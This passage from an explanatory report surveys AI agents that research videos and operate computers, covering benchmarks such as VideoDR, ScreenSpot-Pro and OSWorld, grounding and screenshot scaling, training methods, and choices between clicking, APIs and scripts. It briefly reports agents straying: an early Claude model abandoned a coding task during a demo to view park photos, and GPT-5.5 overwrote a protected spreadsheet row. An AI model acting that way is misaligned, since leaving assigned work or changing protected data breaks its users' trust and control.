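| InternVL3.5-14B | 16.0% | 15.4% |

People averaged 40.2%, below the two strongest models. The choice between workflow and agent made little difference to most scores. For GPT-5.4 it changed the total by two questions out of 500. It had more effect on token use and running time. As a free agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 199,000 tokens per question, compared with about 80,000 in the workflow, and took nearly twice as long.

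The most common errors were numerical mistakes and what the researchers call categorical errors, which they link to misread visual clues. As a free agent, GPT-5.4 got 263 questions wrong, with 123 numerical errors and 99 categorical ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 232 wrong, with 95 numerical errors and 86 categorical ones. Only a few of their failures came from finding no answer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also argue that free agents tend to lose track of the first visual clue during a long search. For example, a small mistake about the museum's identity would misdirect every later query, and the agent couldn't look again to correct it. The workflow's written notes may reduce this risk because they stay available throughout the search.

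The explanation is plausible, but the scores support it only weakly. On the 217 questions that people found hardest, GPT-5.4 answered five fewer correctly as a free agent than in the workflow, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered four more. Both models did better as free agents on the longest videos, where the agent would be expected to lose more clues. The error categories don't count lost clues separately, so they can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

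### Training agents to watch and search

VideoDR is a set of questions, while Video-DeepResearch is an agent that a different team trained and then tested on those questions. VideoSearcher is another such agent. Both agents' scores on VideoDR are whole percentages, which suggests that they come from an earlier set of 100 questions, so they shouldn't be compared with the scores in the table above.

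In *Video-DeepResearch*, Fang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often existing models used the tools they were given, before training an agent of their own. On VideoDR, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B made an average of 1.27 text searches or page visits per question, but only 0.10 visual tool calls. GPT-5 scored 57% with an average of 0.12 tool calls of any kind, so it answered most questions without looking anything up. Fang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to facts memorised in training. But GPT-5 also received the video, so it may have recognised something in the frames and remembered the rest.

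Their agent has one tool that selects a frame and another that crops an object and searches for matching images. It can also run text searches and open web pages. To collect example runs, they first gave a larger model only the two visual tools, so it had to examine objects in several frames. Once it had gathered enough visual evidence or reached a limit, they added the text tools and asked for an answer. They kept about 7,000 runs that ended with a correct answer.

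The team trained two versions of the agent on these runs and on 7,000 text-only examples. It then trained them on 2,000 questions of moderate difficulty, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as WebWatcher. The stronger version's score rose from 42% to 68% on VideoDR and from 43.5% to 60.0% on VideoDR-Bench, the team's own set of 200 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same tools scored 63% and 55%.

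For the other version, they measured the average score on the two tests after each addition to the training.

| Training so far | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| 4,000 video runs | 46.0% |
| 7,000 video runs | 53.0% |
| Plus 7,000 text-only examples | 56.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 59.3% |

Most of the gain came from the example runs, as with the image agents. All the video runs used the two-stage procedure, so the comparison doesn't show whether holding back the text tools made a difference. Using tools more often is not enough by itself to score well. The untrained model made 1.82 visual calls per question on VideoDR but scored 38%, well below GPT-5 with no visual calls.

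VideoSearcher divides the visual work more finely, with one tool to select a stretch of video, a second to find a single frame and a third to enlarge part of it. Two other tools search the web, one with text and the other with an image. For training data, Gao and colleagues started with existing questions about images, identified the object in each, found videos showing it and rewrote the questions to fit the videos. They trained the agent on 3,811 example runs, then used 3,285 harder questions for reinforcement learning.

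The reinforcement learning treats correct answers and good tool use separately. For each question, the program compares four attempts by the agent, first on whether their answers are right. It then compares tool use only among the correct attempts, so that an agent can't gain by searching a lot and answering wrongly. The first few useful searches raise the tool reward, but too many lower it, and failed or duplicate searches add nothing. The two comparisons enter the training objective with different weights:

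```text
L = 1.0 × L_answer + 0.15 × L_tools
```

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. L_answer is the loss for correct answers, and L_tools is the loss for tool use. If fewer than two attempts at a question are correct, the program skips the tool comparison for that question.

The 8-billion-parameter version of VideoSearcher scored 53% on VideoDR, up from 28% for the same model with tools but no extra training. On a new set of 278 questions, its score rose from 30.9% to 51.8%. Most of the gain came from training on example runs, which alone raised the scores to 46% and 47.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, with the same tools but none of this training, scored 77% and 65.1%.

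Gao and colleagues also tested the agent with only some of its tools. On VideoDR it scored 12% with just the video tools, 43% with just the search tools, and 53% with both. The search tools matter more because VideoDR's answers are on the web, but a closer look at the video helps the agent search for the right thing.

Other teams report similar gains. VideoRover, which started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as VideoSearcher, rose from 29% to 56% on VideoDR. *AdaVDR* (2026) reports a gain of 29 points for an agent that learns to use only the tools a question needs.

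### Results for newer models

VideoDR and the papers on the two trained agents do not test the strongest current models, but more recent tests cover models from mid-2026. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 51.9% of questions on the live-web part of Video-BrowseComp. It scored 64.0% when the question named details such as the video's title or date, but 30.4% when it had to combine several sources.

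Liang, Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test in September 2026 (*GroundedVDR*). Each of the 100 questions has a video and a list of facts that an agent should establish from the video and the web. The agent must submit evidence with its answer, including times in the video and quotations from web pages, which makes it possible to tell a well-supported answer from a guess.

| Who answered | Correct answers | Video facts supported | Web facts supported |
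|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0% | 77.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 37.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.0% | 40.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.0% | 43.5% | 16.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 44.0% | 19.8% | 13.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, but supplied all the required web evidence for only 8% of them. No other system did better on that measure. Some evidence may be missing because an agent used a fact without listing it or reached the answer by another valid route. The human experts' evidence was also incomplete, but they supported about twice as many of the required facts as GPT-5.6 Sol. Users therefore have less evidence for checking the model's answers than for checking the experts' answers.

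The models ran in different harnesses, mostly coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, and had to install any extra video software themselves. The scores therefore reflect each model together with its harness, and the models might score higher with purpose-built video tools. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4, so the current best performance is unknown.

Liang, Wang and colleagues examined some of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers. In some cases, the model had picked the wrong object or event in the video and then researched it competently. In others, it saw the right object but linked it to the wrong artist or work once it began searching the web. It also sometimes reached the right page but took the wrong date or edition from it. Good sources didn't correct the first two kinds of mistake because the information in them was accurate but about the wrong thing.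 The researchers suggest that agents keep an explicit record of what they have established from the video, check each new search result against it and look again when the two conflict.

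## Operating a web page from screenshots

To get a district's leakage figures from the Northdale site, an agent has to open a menu and pick the district. A computer-use agent usually does this from screenshots, so it has to recognise the menu in an image and then specify exactly where to click.

### Looking and acting in a loop

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the loop used by the model behind Operator, a web agent released in January 2025. Software adds a screenshot to the model's context. The model reasons about what to do next, based on current and past screenshots and actions, and outputs an action such as a click. The software carries it out and takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model decides that the task is finished or that the user must step in, for instance to enter login details.

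Suppose a user wants the leakage figure for a district called Eastbrook. A run might go like this:

| Latest screenshot | Intention | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A menu reading "Choose a district" | Open the menu | Click at (412, 233) |
| A list of districts from A to D | Find Eastbrook | Scroll down |
| The list, now with Eastbrook on it | Select Eastbrook | Click at (405, 310) |
| An empty panel | Let the figures load | Wait |
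| "Eastbrook: 17.8% lost in 2023" | Report the figure | Finish |

Each screenshot also shows whether the previous action worked. If the first click had missed, the second screenshot would have shown the menu still closed, and the agent could have tried again. An agent that skips this check may assume the menu is open and click on whatever is in its place.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, define the loop formally for their test of desktop tasks. At step *t* the computer is in a state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t, such as a screenshot. It chooses an action a_t, which moves the computer to a new state:

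```text
s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)
```

T stands for what the computer does in response. The agent never sees the full state. For example, a screenshot may not show whether a file has unsaved changes or what is in a window behind the current one.

The actions in OSWorld cover everything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard, including dragging, scrolling and key combinations. The agent writes each action as a short piece of code, such as `click(300, 540)`. Three special actions let it wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives Claude a similar set of 17 actions, one of which zooms in on part of the screen.

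### Screenshots, accessibility trees and page code

An agent can receive a web page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree or page code, and each leaves out some information.

| Input | What it gives the agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The page as a person sees it, with charts, colours and layout | Content further down the page, closed menus, link addresses |
| Accessibility tree | The text and the names and types of controls, often with their positions | The contents of pictures, controls without labels, most of the visual design |
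| Page code | All the text and structure the site has sent, including hidden parts | The contents of pictures, and how the page looks once drawn |

With an accessibility tree, the model can pick a control from a list instead of estimating its position from pixels, which is difficult. But trees can be very long. Xie and colleagues found that the raw tree for a desktop contained millions of tokens, so they kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the relevant items. Some programs also provide a poor tree or none at all.

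In 2024 tests, GPT-4V completed 5.3% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also had the accessibility tree. Adding the tree lowered Gemini-Pro-Vision's score from 5.8% to 3.5%. The tests also included Set-of-Marks, in which software draws a numbered box around each control and the model answers with a number. This worked about as well as the tree for GPT-4V, but on a spreadsheet the boxes around all the cells can clutter the picture.

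*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Each of its 2,910 short tasks is built around one type of web control, such as a date picker. Agents could take up to 20 steps per task.

| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot with numbered boxes | Screenshot and tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
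| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |

Browser-Use is an open-source harness that adds information from the page code. It also lets the model take up to four actions per step, while the other set-ups allow one, so its higher scores don't come from the page code alone.

GPT-5 mini gained 34 points from the tree, whereas GPT-5.4 did slightly better without it. A model that can already find controls in a screenshot apparently benefits less from a list of them. The benefit also depends on the page. With moderate clutter, GPT-5.4 scored 72.6% from screenshots alone and 82.3% with the tree. Across all the models, moderate clutter lowered screenshot-only scores by 14.3 points and scores with the tree by only 0.2.

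### Hitting the right place

Grounding means turning an intention such as "open the menu" into a position on the screen. This is difficult, partly because many harnesses shrink a screenshot before passing it to the model.

Suppose the agent's screen is 3840 pixels wide and 2160 high, and the harness shrinks each screenshot to 1280 by 720. Every length is then a third of its original size, and an icon 24 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide. The model gives its click as a position in the small image, so the harness has to multiply by three before it moves the mouse:

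```text
scale factor    = 3840 / 1280 = 2160 / 720 = 3
model's click   = (412, 233)
click on screen = (412 × 3, 233 × 3) = (1236, 699)
```

The same multiplication enlarges any error. If the model aims for the centre of the icon and is off by 5 pixels to one side, the real click lands 15 pixels from the centre. The icon extends only 12 pixels from its centre, so the click misses. With a 5-pixel error on the full-size screenshot, the click would have hit the icon.

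A harness can also get the scaling wrong. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that screenshots of 1920 by 1080 or more are shrunk without notice before they reach the Claude 4.6 models. A harness that doesn't allow for this will click in the wrong place even when the model has found the right one. The guide recommends shrinking 4K screenshots before sending them, but to no less than 960 by 540, because small controls lose too much detail below that size.

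Zooming in avoids much of the problem. If the agent asks for a 1280 by 720 piece of the real screen with its top left corner at (600, 350), the icon is 24 pixels wide again. The harness only adds the corner's position to the click, so a click at (636, 349) in this piece corresponds to (1236, 699) on the screen, and a 5-pixel error stays at 5 pixels. However, the agent has to zoom in on the right area, and each zoom takes an extra action.

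*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding on full-size screenshots of professional programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of the software captured the screenshots while they worked, marked a target in each and wrote an instruction for it. There are 1,581 instructions, and an answer is correct if the click falls inside the target. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, which on a 3840 by 2160 screen is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide.

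| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 0.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Early 2025 | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with a second look | Early 2025 | 40.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B guided by GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 48.1% |
| GUI-Spotlight | October 2025 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 92.7% |

OS-Atlas-7B, a small model trained for grounding, was the best single model at first. It found 28.1% of the targets with text on them but only 4.0% of the icons. Li and colleagues suggest that professional icons are rare in the web data most models train on.

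The "second look" works like the zoom described above. OS-Atlas-7B makes a first guess, the software cuts out a 1024-by-1024-pixel square around it, and the model guesses again within the square. This more than doubled its score without further training. With a smaller square of 512 pixels, the model scored only 25.1%, because the square cut off the surroundings that help identify a control. The method also fails when the first guess is far off. For example, when asked to delete a file, the model started in a code editor in the background and never reached the file window.

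To fix this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest where to search. In the file example, it directed the search to the open file window and then to the bar of buttons along the top. GPT-4o scored below 1% when it had to click by itself, so it could evidently suggest where such a button tends to be but couldn't give its coordinates.

Newer models need much less help. OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are all without tools. GPT-6 Astra still misses about one target in 14. If it missed that often on every click, it would make ten clicks without a miss only 47% of the time. Real tasks are usually easier, since most web buttons are larger than these targets and the agent can correct a miss it sees in the next screenshot.

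### Controls that need several small actions

After finding a control, an agent still has to operate it correctly. One ComponentBench page shows three similar tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and then click that table's Apply button. A program checks the final state, so an agent that sets both filters correctly but doesn't click Apply fails the task.

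People found such tasks easy, needing an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. The agents' results varied widely with the type of control. The figures below are averages for six models.

| Type of control | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | 57.4% | 72.1% | 29.7% |
| Sliders and similar controls | 56.2% | 53.8% | 74.0% |
| Advanced editors | 46.4% | 67.8% | 83.6% |
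| Dates and times | 59.4% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Choosing from fixed options | 79.0% | 85.7% | 97.2% |
| Commands and navigation | 83.1% | 96.1% | 97.3% |

Some of the controls that agents find hardest take a person only one or two movements. Agents succeeded in only 24.4% of tasks that involved resizing a table column, 38.3% of those with a movable divider between two panels and 39.9% of those with a slider that sets a range. Browser-Use does badly at dragging because it acts through the page code, which can't reproduce a real drag on, for example, a board of movable cards.

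Small errors matter when an agent drags a slider. Suppose a slider is 300 pixels long and runs from 0 to 100, so each unit takes up 3 pixels. If the screenshot is shrunk to a third of its size, each unit takes up only one pixel, and a 5-pixel error in the model's answer sets the slider to 55 instead of 50. The agent sees the wrong value, drags again and may overshoot in the other direction. Many sliders also respond to the arrow keys, which change the value by a fixed amount, but the agent has to choose to use them.

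Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed runs by their main cause. In about 20%, the agent found the right slider or similar control but couldn't set its value. In another 20%, it lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a text selection, before it could use it. It left out the final confirmation, such as Apply or Save, in 12% and chose the wrong target in 11%. These shares are rough; a language model that separately classified one agent's failures attributed 32% to wrong targets and 20% to missing confirmations. More than half of the failed runs ended with the agent repeating the same action, usually because it had got stuck for one of the other reasons.

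They also built a harder set of 912 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 65.4% of these from screenshots alone. Its successful attempts took 67 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for a person. The model might do better in Anthropic's own harness, partly because the experiment's harness doesn't show the mouse pointer. The study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half of 2026. These newer models are much better at grounding, which should help with small targets. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test dragging, so it's unclear from their scores whether they have also mastered sliders and dividers.

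### Delays and pages that change

An agent sees the screen as a series of still pictures instead of watching it continuously as a person would. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares this to a flipbook and notes that the agent can miss a notification that appears only briefly.

The page may also change between the screenshot and the click. Suppose a notice loads at the top of the Northdale page in that time and pushes everything else down by 60 pixels. The model's click at (1236, 699), which matched the menu's position in the screenshot, now lands above it. An agent that works from the accessibility tree or page code is less likely to miss, because it can name the control and let the software look up its current position.

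There is plenty of time for such changes. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of computer-use agents on identical virtual machines. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds and 5.9 rounds of looking and acting per task, or about 15 seconds per round. Most of that time went on the model's work and any waiting it requested.

A screenshot can also be taken too early, before the program has responded to an action. Typical harnesses take two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot, which incidentally gives the program time to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster system that returns the screenshot within 28 milliseconds. This cut the time for carrying out actions and taking screenshots from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a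 Save As window but got a screenshot taken before the window appeared. It requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the window.

A wait of about a tenth of a second would have been enough. Anthropic's instructions for its 2024 tool, which the programmer Simon Willison published on his blog, told the model to try another screenshot if a program was slow to open. The researchers found that current models can't choose suitable waits for a faster system, probably because they were trained only with slower ones.

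Taking several actions per round saves more time. When the researchers limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per round at its highest reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Grouping actions is risky because the model chooses the later ones using a screenshot taken before the first. Typing a name and pressing Enter together is usually safe, but it is less safe to click on a list that the previous click should have opened.

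The table shows some of the results on 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld. Scores include partial credit.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest tested | 91.6% | 127 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds |

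More reasoning can make an agent faster. With the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview, moving from low to medium reasoning raised the score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds. At the low setting, the model wasted many steps, for example by trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same change doubled the time without changing the score.

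### Progress on OSWorld

OSWorld has been the main test of computer use since 2024. It has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, with programs such as Chrome, an email client, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A script checks the result of each task, for example by opening the file the agent should have changed.

Most tasks are short. In one, the agent must download the lecture slides for the remaining weeks of a programming course into an open folder, keeping the file names. In others, it must delete Amazon's cookies from the browser or set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. About a quarter of the tasks involve more than one program. Thirty are impossible, and the agent should recognise this and stop.

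Computer science students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best agent in the original study, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree without screenshots, completed 12.2%.

In July 2025, the benchmark's makers released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), it fixes about 300 reported problems, including websites that had changed and checkers that rejected valid solutions. The later scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. These scores are for general models that worked from screenshots with the mouse and keyboard.

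| Date | Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree only | Original | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | Operator's model | Original | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 86.0% |

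Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model trained for computer use. It scored 14.9%, nearly twice the 7.7% of the next-best model working from screenshots. Its lead over GPT-4, which did not rely on screenshots alone, was small. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was slow, often made mistakes and couldn't yet drag. While staff were recording a demonstration, the model left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

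Operator's model was far better but still unreliable. In ten attempts at each of several tasks, it created a shopping list in a to-do app every time, but found a suitable house on a property site and a concert hall to hire only three times each. When the concert hall request gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, it succeeded eight times out of ten, so part of the difficulty was working out how to use an unfamiliar page.

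Scores from the two versions of OSWorld are not fully comparable. Operator's model scored 38.1% in OpenAI's own test and at most 31.3% on OSWorld-Verified. Scores also depend on how many steps a model is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the Verified tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Neither effect is large enough to explain a rise from 15% to 86% in under two years.

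The best result on the leaderboard in August 2026 was 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a harness that can also act by running code. GPT-6 Astra came out later and is not listed. It scored 91.6% in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, but the two scores are not directly comparable because those tests used fewer tasks and gave partial credit.

Claude Fable 5 scores well above the human score, but that score comes from students using unfamiliar programs, and experienced users would probably do better. The students also took the original version of the test, whose checker may have wrongly failed some of their attempts. Still, the best agents can now complete most desktop tasks that take a newcomer a couple of minutes. The test's successor, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks.

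### How models learn to use a screen

Grounding models are trained on screenshots in which the positions of the controls are known. Each example pairs text, such as "Save button", with a position, and the model learns to predict the position from the screenshot and the text. Developers can extract these pairs automatically in very large numbers. UGround, an early grounding model, used about 10 million.

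Later work needed far fewer training examples. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an openly available model already trained to operate interfaces, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to narrow its view in stages. Reinforcement learning suits grounding because software can check whether a click falls inside the target. With 18,500 examples, the model reached 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The same training added 11.9 points to the score of a general model that had not been specially trained for interfaces.

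A model that can click a target accurately must also learn which target to choose. Developers teach it this by fine-tuning it on example runs, as with the image and video agents, but here the runs are often recordings of people using a computer. XLANG Lab attributed the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA, the strongest models with published methods in mid-2025, mainly to large collections of such recordings. The recordings are expensive to make, and the public collections at the time were small and mostly covered websites and phones.

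Developers can then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks in a virtual computer and a program checks the results. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Operator's model. Newer open models include MolmoWeb and Fara-1.5. Aggarwal and colleagues note that such models often train in large numbers of automatically generated environments with built-in checks.

Training in a few programs can carry over to others. Anthropic trained its first computer-use model on simple software such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the model learned to use other programs. Anthropic also had to teach the model to count pixels accurately, because it worked out where to click by calculating how far to move the pointer.

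This has limits in a small model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed only 12.6% of the ComponentBench tasks and ran out of steps on 87% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, completed 85.4% from the same kind of screenshots. But another specialised model, H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B, scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April 2026, ahead of every general model listed at the time.

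## Choosing between reading text, clicking and writing code

An agent that can operate a screen can often fetch a page as text instead, or get the same data through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a site or program accepts from other software. It can also write and run a script. Many agents now have all four options and choose between them for each small part of a task.

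| Route | Speed and cost | What it can reach | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch text | Fast and cheap | Content that arrives in the page code | Not noticing that something is missing |
| Call an API | Fast and cheap | Whatever the owner chooses to offer | Using data that differ from what the page shows |
| Run a script | Takes work to write, then cheap to repeat | Any file, page or API that code can open | Repeating one error in every row |
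| Operate the screen | Slow and expensive | Almost anything a person can use | Misclicking or misreading a value |

### One catalogue, four routes

Suppose a shop's website lists 2,400 water pumps. A user wants the name and price of every pump that is in stock and moves at least 50 litres a minute. Sixty pumps qualify, and the site shows 20 per page.

Fetching text works well if the site puts its filters in the page address. The agent then needs only three fetches:

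```text
/pumps?in_stock=yes&min_flow=50&page=1
/pumps?in_stock=yes&min_flow=50&page=2
/pumps?in_stock=yes&min_flow=50&page=3
```

But the agent has to use the site's exact address format. If it guesses `flow_min` instead of `min_flow`, the site may ignore that part and return every pump in stock. The text would still look like a normal list of pumps and prices, so the agent might not detect the mistake. A plain fetch would also miss any products that the site sends later, like the Northdale district figures.

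If the shop has an API, the agent can request the same pumps and receive labelled records. The start of a reply might look like this:

```text
total: 60
name: Aquaflow 60    price: 189.00 EUR    flow: 62    in stock: yes
```

The labels make it harder to confuse a price with a delivery charge, and the agent can see from the total how many pumps to expect. However, the shop may require an API key or restrict access, and the API may give the standard price while the website shows a discount.

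A script is most useful when there are many pages. In this one, `get_pumps` stands for whichever method the agent uses to get a page of results:

```python
rows, page = [], 1
while True:
    pumps = get_pumps(in_stock=True, min_flow=50, page=page)
    if not pumps:
        break
    rows += [(p["name"], p["price"]) for p in pumps]
    page += 1
```

The model writes these lines once and doesn't have to read or copy each price itself, so they can collect prices from 60 pages as easily as from three. But if the page shows an old price before the sale price and the script takes the first number, every discounted pump will have the wrong price. The agent should check a few rows against the page.

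To use the screen, the agent opens the page, ticks "In stock", types 50 into a box and presses Apply. If each screenshot shows seven pumps, reading all three pages takes nine screenshots, which brings the total to about 13 rounds of looking and acting. Aggarwal and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per round for GPT-6 Astra, so the task takes just over three minutes. With 600 matching pumps, it would take more than 20 minutes. But the agent needs no API or knowledge of the site's addresses, and it sees the same prices as a customer.

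An agent can also combine these methods. It might set the filters on screen, copy the resulting page address into a script that collects the prices, and then check two or three of them on screen.

### ChatGPT agent

Until July 2025, OpenAI offered these abilities in separate products. Operator could click through websites but couldn't analyse a subject in depth or write a detailed report. Deep research could do both, but it couldn't set a filter or read pages behind a login. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), users often gave Operator requests that suited deep research better.

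ChatGPT agent combines a text browser, a visual browser that it operates through the graphical interface, a terminal for running commands, and direct access to APIs. It can get a user's appointments through an API, read long documents in the text browser and use the visual browser for sites designed mainly for people. All of these tools run on one virtual computer, so the agent can download a file in a browser, change it in the terminal and view the result in the visual browser.

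The agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, 17.4 points above deep research. This doesn't show how much the visual browser helped, because the agent also used a new model, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* places in the same family as o3. The terminal may also have contributed, and LongCat-2.5's later score shows that an agent can do very well on this test without clicking. To measure the visual browser's contribution, OpenAI would have to run the same model with and without it.

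In the launch results, ChatGPT agent scored 35.3% on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 spreadsheet-editing questions, and 45.5% when it could edit the spreadsheet files directly. People scored 71.3%.

### How models divide their work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's test of 108 long desktop tasks, analyses how four models tried to solve them. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the graphical interface. MiniMax M3 spent 24% on retries and changes of approach, the highest share of the four. It scored zero on 45% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. XLANG Lab suggests that wavering between approaches is itself a cause of failure.

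The paper's appendix gives noticeably different figures. GPT-5.5 labelled each run with one main approach, and people checked the labels. The appendix also counts complete and partial successes, and the zero-score rates below are the share of runs that were neither.

| Model | Mainly code, APIs and files | Mainly clicking | Both together | Mainly wavering | Zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 6% |
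| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 27% | 47% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 14% | 62% | 7% | 13% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13% | 11% | 33% | 43% | 41% |

In both sets of figures, GPT-5.5 relies mostly on code, and MiniMax M3 wavers most and has the most zero scores. However, the appendix doesn't show a consistent link between wavering and zero scores, since Opus 4.7 wavered more often than Sonnet 4.6 but had fewer zeros.

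MiniMax M3 was also the weakest of the four models overall. A weak model is more likely to get stuck and try another approach, so switching may be a result of failure as well as a cause. The analysis covers only one run per model on each task, and XLANG Lab treats the patterns as descriptive. The results also do not show that code is better than clicking, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same average score, about 49% with partial credit.

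The two models failed in different ways. In one task, they had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet while new messages changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed a late approval. In another task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial about an animated slide transition and identified the right effects, but it generated the animation as a series of images when the task required editable slides.

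Code worked better in Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player has to jump over obstacles in time. GPT-5.5 added a script to the page that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. This avoided the delays of working from screenshots.

### Interfaces made for agents

Having agents operate the screen may be a temporary solution. They have to find buttons and menus because developers designed most software for people, and better interfaces for agents could make much of this work unnecessary.

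*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) tests how much the interface matters. An agent was given the same tasks in four releases of each of six desktop programs, including the drawing program Inkscape and the mapping program QGIS. The agent used the commands that each program accepts from code, and only the release changed. With both models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent had a higher success rate on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs.

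The largest gains were in QGIS, where Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to colour the countries on a map by economic output, using ranges of equal width. In the old release, the agent had to work out 11 ranges and build the map's colour scheme from many small commands. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. The new release has a command that creates all the ranges from a single width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

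ANIS is a system that creates commands for agents from a program already on the computer. It tries out possible commands and keeps those whose effects remain after it saves and reopens the file. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes a setting with one that reads the setting back. It can also combine steps that often occur together into one command, such as one that creates a QGIS print layout with a map, legend, scale bar and title.

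| Commands available to DeepSeek V4 Flash | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| ANIS, single steps | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| ANIS, with combined steps | 74.5% | 21,200 |

These results cover 368 tasks in eight programs. The agent used far fewer tokens, but ANIS took 17 to 36 hours to create the commands for each program. ANIS also made the agent worse at some tasks. In the design program FreeCAD, success fell from 96.8% to 77.4%, partly because ANIS had left out commands the agent needed. The experiments did not include an agent that used the screen, so we can't tell from them whether good commands work better than clicking.

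Websites could offer similar commands through WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a site publish tools for agents in the browser. The pump shop might publish a tool with this description:

```text
name:         find_pumps
description:  list pumps that match the filters, with current prices
inputs:       in_stock (yes or no), min_flow (litres per minute)
```

An agent could then get the prices without guessing an address or operating a menu. If it used the wrong filter name, the site could return an error instead of a misleading list.

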